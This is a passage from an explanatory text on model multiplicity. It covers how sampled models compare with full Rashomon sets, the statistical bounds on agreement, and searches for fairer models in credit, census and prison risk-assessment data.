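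The study then counts the people whose conflict ratio exceeds a threshold. Compared with the count from a complete list of near-optimal decision trees, the count from sampled trees was too high on the student dropout and COMPAS data and mostly too low on the European Social Survey data.

These gaps are not purely sampling errors, because the complete list gives every tree equal weight, while a sampler favours the trees that ordinary training tends to produce. Equal weight is not obviously more correct, since two trees that apply the same splits in a different order can make identical predictions and still be counted separately.

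Some limits hold for any weighting. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, derive the lowest average consistency that K yes-or-no models can have. If L is their average error rate, μ = K·L and f is the fractional part of μ, then

average consistency ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − f(1 − f)] / C(K, 2)

The models disagree most when their errors fall evenly across people, as with the four classifiers from Marx and colleagues, which are each wrong about a different quarter of the cases. With K = 4 and L = 0.25, μ is 1 and the limit is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5, which is their actual consistency.

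For a very large pool, the lower limit on average consistency approaches 1 − 2L(1 − L). No model in a Rashomon set has an error rate above the cut-off, so a researcher can substitute the cut-off for L, as long as it is below 50 percent. If the best error rate is 10 percent and the tolerance is 0.01, the cut-off is 11 percent, and average consistency across the full set, including models that nobody has trained, is at least 0.80. This is an average over people, so consistency for a particular person can still be as low as 0.5.

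### What 1,000 agreeing models prove

Suppose 1,000 independently sampled models all refuse an applicant. If a share p of the models that this sampler produces would approve her, the chance of seeing no approval is (1 − p)^1,000. Setting this to 5 percent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.003

If none of 1,000 sampled models approves an applicant, we can say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 0.3 percent of the sampler's models would approve her. If none of m sampled models approves her, the limit is roughly 3/m.

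This applies to one person at a time. To have 95 percent confidence for 1,000 people at once, one can lower the allowed chance of error for each person from 5 percent to 0.005 percent. If all 1,000 models agree about a person, the limit for that person then rises to about 1 percent.

The models also have to be independent, which rules out successive epochs of one training run and perturbed copies of one network.

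Even with independent models, the limit applies only to models the sampler can produce. Ordinary training, for example, rarely produces a network that ignores income. If 100,000 trained networks all reject the applicant, the limit falls to 0.003 percent, but a near-optimal network that ignores income might still approve her.

### Outcomes that have not appeared yet

A related calculation estimates how much of a sampler's output remains unseen. The Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to the wartime work of Alan Turing and I. J. Good, uses the outcomes that have appeared exactly once:

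estimated coverage = 1 − (number of outcomes seen once) / (number of draws)

Coverage is the probability that the next draw will repeat an outcome already seen. If ten draws give allocation A five times, B three times, and C and D once each, the estimated coverage is 1 − 2/10 = 80 percent.

The 999 networks in the healthcare comparison produced 54 unique allocations. We don't know how many of these appeared exactly once, but at most 53 could have, because the 54th would then have to account for the other 946 networks.

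| What the method varies | Models or draws | Unique allocations | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 1,674 | 502 | at least 70% |
| Training data (bootstrap) | 997 | 997 | 0% |
| Data order (successive epochs) | 959 | 75 | at least 92% |
| Weights (adversarial perturbation) | 999 | 54 | at least 94% |
| Decision rule (partial lottery) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |

The estimate assumes independent draws, so the figures for epochs and perturbed networks are only illustrative. Still, high coverage clearly doesn't mean the search was thorough. Weight perturbation has the highest coverage in the table, but it missed the 54 patients. It had few new allocations left to produce, although the Rashomon set probably contained many more.

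Even a sample with zero coverage can be useful. If the bootstrapped networks are independent, 997 of them are enough to estimate how often each patient gets a place, with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points.

### Listing every good tree

Sparse decision trees, which use only a few yes-or-no questions, are one of the few model classes where researchers can compare a sample with the full set. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) describes TreeFARMS, the algorithm that makes this possible. With only ten yes-or-no features and at most four levels of questions, there are more than 9 × 10^20 possible trees. TreeFARMS rules out most of them without building them.

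Each tree receives a penalty λ for every leaf, meaning every end point where it makes a prediction:

objective = error rate + λ · (number of leaves)

The algorithm first finds the tree with the lowest objective. It then sets the cut-off at (1 + ε) times that value and grows trees one question at a time. At each step, it computes the lowest objective that an unfinished tree could still reach. If this is above the cut-off, it discards the tree and every tree that could grow from it.

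For example, suppose there are 100 cases, λ is 0.01, the best objective is 0.20 and ε is 0.05, so the cut-off is 0.21. A half-finished tree has four leaves, and the leaves that will not change contain 18 errors. Even if the other leaves contain no errors, the objective will be at least 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22. More questions would only add leaves, so no tree built from this one can qualify.

With 16 errors, the lowest possible objective would be 0.20, and the tree would pass this test. But if the unfinished part contains two pairs of people with identical features and opposite outcomes, any tree must misclassify one person in each pair. That raises the minimum to 0.22 and rules this tree out too.

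The remaining trees share many of their parts, so TreeFARMS stores each part once. If there are 1,000 good ways to continue on each side of the first question, and every combination meets the cut-off, 2,000 stored parts represent a million trees. Even so, on COMPAS, with λ at 0.005 and a cut-off 15 percent above the best objective, there are about 10^12 trees, too many to fit in memory. Xin and colleagues then draw trees from the stored structure, giving each the same chance.

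### How close a small sample comes

The AI Act study used TreeFARMS to test a simple sampler that trains many trees, varying the training data and parameters such as tree depth, and keeps the accurate ones. On COMPAS, 500 sampled trees had an ambiguity of 0.48, compared with 0.52 for the full set of over two million trees. The sample thus contained at most 0.025 percent of the trees but was enough to identify about 92 percent of the people who get conflicting predictions from the full set.

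Xin and colleagues describe many good sparse trees as hard to obtain through sampling, and report that random forests do not sample the Rashomon set well. But a sample can miss almost every tree and still find most of the conflicts, because ambiguity is a count of people, and a person is included if even one tree contradicts the others about her. A researcher who needs one particular tree, such as the one that relies least on race, can't assume that a sample will contain it.

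The number of models mattered less than what the researchers varied between them. In the artificial data, 10,000 trees trained on the same 8,000 cases mostly agreed, even in the region where the labels were random. Only 200 trees, each trained on a bootstrap sample of 800 cases, showed much more of the conflict between models.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they predicted whether people in US census survey data had a job, training 253 trees with each method. Training on a fixed data set found the least conflict, and bootstrap samples did about as well as entirely new data. Random feature subsets found less conflict than either of those two, unlike in the healthcare comparison, but each census tree lost only one of 13 features. The tolerance was also wide, since the best tree was 77.6 percent accurate and trees with 67.6 percent accuracy still qualified.

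### From trees to neural networks

A few hundred neural networks would probably not come as close. A sparse tree has few leaves, and changing the prediction at one leaf affects everyone in it. A few hundred different trees can therefore change the predictions of most people whose predictions can change at all. A flexible network can, in principle, change one person's prediction without changing anyone else's.

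Hsu and Calmon imagine an extreme case in which every near-optimal model errs about a different person. With 10,000 people, a sample of 500 such models would show an ambiguity of 5 percent, while the ambiguity of the full set would be 100 percent. Real training runs change many predictions at once, so the gap is probably smaller, but nobody can list the full set to measure it.

Researchers can still compare samplers that use the same valid cut-off. Each gives a lower bound on ambiguity, so the highest lower bound is the closest to the true value. The sampler that gives the highest bound can change with the data: dropout mostly revealed more multiplicity than retraining did on tabular data, but less on images. Pooling the models from several samplers under one cut-off gives an ambiguity at least as high as that from any single sampler.

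### When an estimate settles

Many researchers stop sampling when the estimate stops changing. Apicella and colleagues chose pools of 100 networks partly on this basis. They drew 500 random resamples of various sizes from their pools and computed the share of networks within the tolerance.

| Networks in the resample | Median standard deviation of the share | Median deviation from the full pool's share |
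|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.097 | 0.143 |
| 20 | 0.074 | 0.082 |
| 50 | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.032 | 0.012 |

With ten times as many networks, the standard deviation fell to about a third. The standard deviation of an ordinary average shrinks at about the same rate, so halving the value at 100 networks would probably take around 400. In the least stable quarter of the settings, the standard deviation was still at least 0.066 with 100 networks.

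Small pools also tend to give too high a share of qualifying models, because a larger pool usually has a better best model, which makes the cut-off stricter. If accuracies follow a bell curve and the tolerance equals one standard deviation, about a third of a pool of ten will qualify on average, but only about 8 percent of a pool of 100. The share can keep falling beyond 100 networks, though more and more slowly.

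The test compares every resample with the pool it came from, so it cannot detect networks that none of the 100 runs reached, and agreement with the full pool is bound to improve as the resamples grow. Apicella and colleagues state that their pools contain only models their training procedure can reach, and that 100 networks may not be enough for other data or other measures. Ambiguity may need more networks because it can jump when a rare model is added to the sample.

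### More models from the same training

Gradient boosting builds a model in stages, each of which corrects the errors left by the previous ones, and adds up the stages to get the final score. *RashomonGB* (Hsu, Brugere and colleagues, 2024) trains several candidates at every stage and then combines them freely, which gives many more candidate models without extra training.

Suppose a model has two stages, with two candidates for each. The first-stage candidates add 0.3 or 0.1 to an applicant's score, and the second-stage candidates add 0.1 or −0.2. The four combinations therefore add 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1. Training two complete models would take the same amount of work but give only two scores. With m candidates at each of T stages, there are m^T combinations.

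In experiments on tabular data, Hsu and colleagues trained ten candidates at each of ten stages, which takes as much computation as training ten complete models. Recombining two candidates per stage gave 2^10 = 1,024 models. Three per stage would have given 59,049, more than they could store. On census data for about 1.6 million people, producing one model's predictions took 0.02 seconds with recombination and 0.4 seconds with retraining.

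At the same loss limit, the recombined models gave higher multiplicity estimates than the ten retrained ones on the census and credit card data. On the contraceptive-use data, only one retrained model met the stricter limits, so retraining showed no multiplicity. With a looser limit, the two methods gave similar results.

Hsu and colleagues treat a higher value as a better estimate. This is correct for worst-case measures if every sampled model belongs to the Rashomon set. But they also apply the rule to pairwise disagreement, which is an average, so a higher estimate may be further from the full set's value.

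The paper also describes the method as a "local" exploration and retraining as a global one. All candidates at a stage correct the same errors, and two random combinations share about half of their stages. The 1,024 models are therefore far from independent, so the 0.3 percent limit does not apply when they all agree about a person.

### Drawing from every possible list of predictions

Dai and colleagues set aside model classes altogether and treat any list of yes-or-no predictions for N people as a model. There are 2^N such lists. Their reference is the list that makes the more likely prediction for everyone. If person i has a probability pᵢ of a positive outcome, reversing her prediction costs

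wᵢ = |2pᵢ − 1|

correct predictions on average. A list belongs to the Rashomon set if its reversals cost at most N·ε in total.

To draw lists with equal probability, they use Gibbs sampling, which changes one prediction at a time:

1. Start with the reference list.
2. Go through the people in random order. If reversing a person's prediction would keep the total cost within the limit, toss a fair coin to decide whether to reverse it. Otherwise, leave it as in the reference list.
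3. Repeat this for 500 rounds, then save a list after every tenth round.

With 100 people and a tolerance of 0.02, reversing predictions can add at most 2 to the total loss. Suppose the other reversals already add 1.5. Reversing the prediction for someone with a probability of 0.55 adds 0.1, which is within the limit, so a coin toss decides whether to reverse it. Reversing the prediction for someone with a probability of 0.95 would add 0.9 and exceed the limit, so her prediction stays as it is.

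Dai and colleagues applied this to German credit, US census and health insurance data. The lists used almost the entire tolerance, because there are far more ways to make many reversals than few. For the credit data, raising the tolerance from 0.005 to 0.02 increased the number of qualifying lists from about 5 × 10^65 to 6 × 10^119. They also trained linear models in the ordinary way and kept those that met the same cut-off. These models used only about 40, 15 and 2 percent of the tolerance on the three data sets, so ordinary training produces models quite unlike a typical member of this set.

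Worst cases and averages can also differ widely within the set. For the credit data, with 1,000 people and a tolerance of 0.02, the total penalty can be as high as 20, and reversing any one person's prediction adds at most 1. So for every person, some qualifying list reverses their prediction, which makes ambiguity 100 percent. Yet a random list reverses only about 12 percent of predictions.

Giving every list the same chance of being sampled does not give every neural network the same chance, because many networks make the same predictions for these people. Some lists also treat two people with identical features differently, which no ordinary network can do. Dai and colleagues point out that an organisation could still produce such lists by adding randomness to a model's decisions. The method thus measures how much freedom the tolerance leaves, including the freedom to make decisions that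 a given model class would never make.

### Searching for one model

Random draws are a poor way to find an unusual model. Dai and colleagues compared them with a direct search for the list of predictions with the smallest gap between two groups in the share of positive predictions. The search reverses the predictions that narrow the gap and raise the loss least, choosing the best number to reverse in each group, until the gap closes or another reversal would exceed the tolerance. It closed the gap with a tolerance below 0.005 on the credit and health data and slightly above 0.02 on the census data.

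On the credit data, with a tolerance of 0.02, Dai and colleagues suggest that the fairest of 40 random lists could reduce the gap by 46 percent. That figure is for the fairest 2.5 percent of lists, and 40 draws have only about a 64 percent chance of including one of them. A 95 percent chance requires 119 draws. On the health data, random lists hardly helped, although random linear models did better. With so many people, the reversals in the two groups tend to average out, so nearly all random lists have a similar gap. Someone who drew 1,000 of them and found no fair one might wrongly conclude that fairness requires giving up more accuracy than it does.

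The direct search has drawbacks too. It uses each person's group membership, and legal scholars disagree about when this is allowed. It can also concentrate the changed predictions in one group. In the credit data, closing the gap reversed the predictions of 11.6 percent of women and 3.3 percent of men, compared with 6.2 and 5.1 percent in random lists.

Singh and Castillo searched among scoring systems with whole-number points, a model class that prisons could use directly. They used data on 17,542 releases from prisons in Catalonia, where staff assess the risk of reoffending with a tool called RisCanvi. Their optimisation program first looked for an accurate scoring system, then searched near it for the one with the smallest differences in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality.

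If such a program runs to completion, it proves that no model in the class and within the tolerance has smaller differences than the one it found, which a sample of any size cannot prove. If the program stops early, it still gives a bound on how much better the best model could be. Singh and Castillo's searches stopped at their time limits of two to four hours, so they found good models without proving that these were the best.

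With a tolerance of 0.01, the largest gap in error rates between groups was at most 5 percentage points on the test data. The improvement is modest, because the scoring systems from the first step already had average gaps of 2.5 points in false positive rates and 5.9 points in false negative rates on the same data.

The searches also left a pool of 78 similarly accurate models with similarly small gaps between groups. On average, two random models from the pool agreed on 91 percent of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70 percent. Smaller random subsets gave similar averages, but this shows only that the pool is consistent with itself. Every model had to have small gaps, and points that never lower the risk score for an unfavourable answer. Singh and Castillo suggest that these requirements may partly explain the high agreement. Scoring systems that do not meet them might disagree more.

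Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any model in the pool assigns. Compared with the scoring systems from the first step, this lowered the false positive rate on the test data from 43.0 to 27.8 percent but raised the false negative rate from 17.0 to 31.1 percent. These results depend on how many models the search finds. An additional model can lower a prisoner's score but never raise it, so a more complete sample would classify more people as low risk, including some who go on to reoffend.
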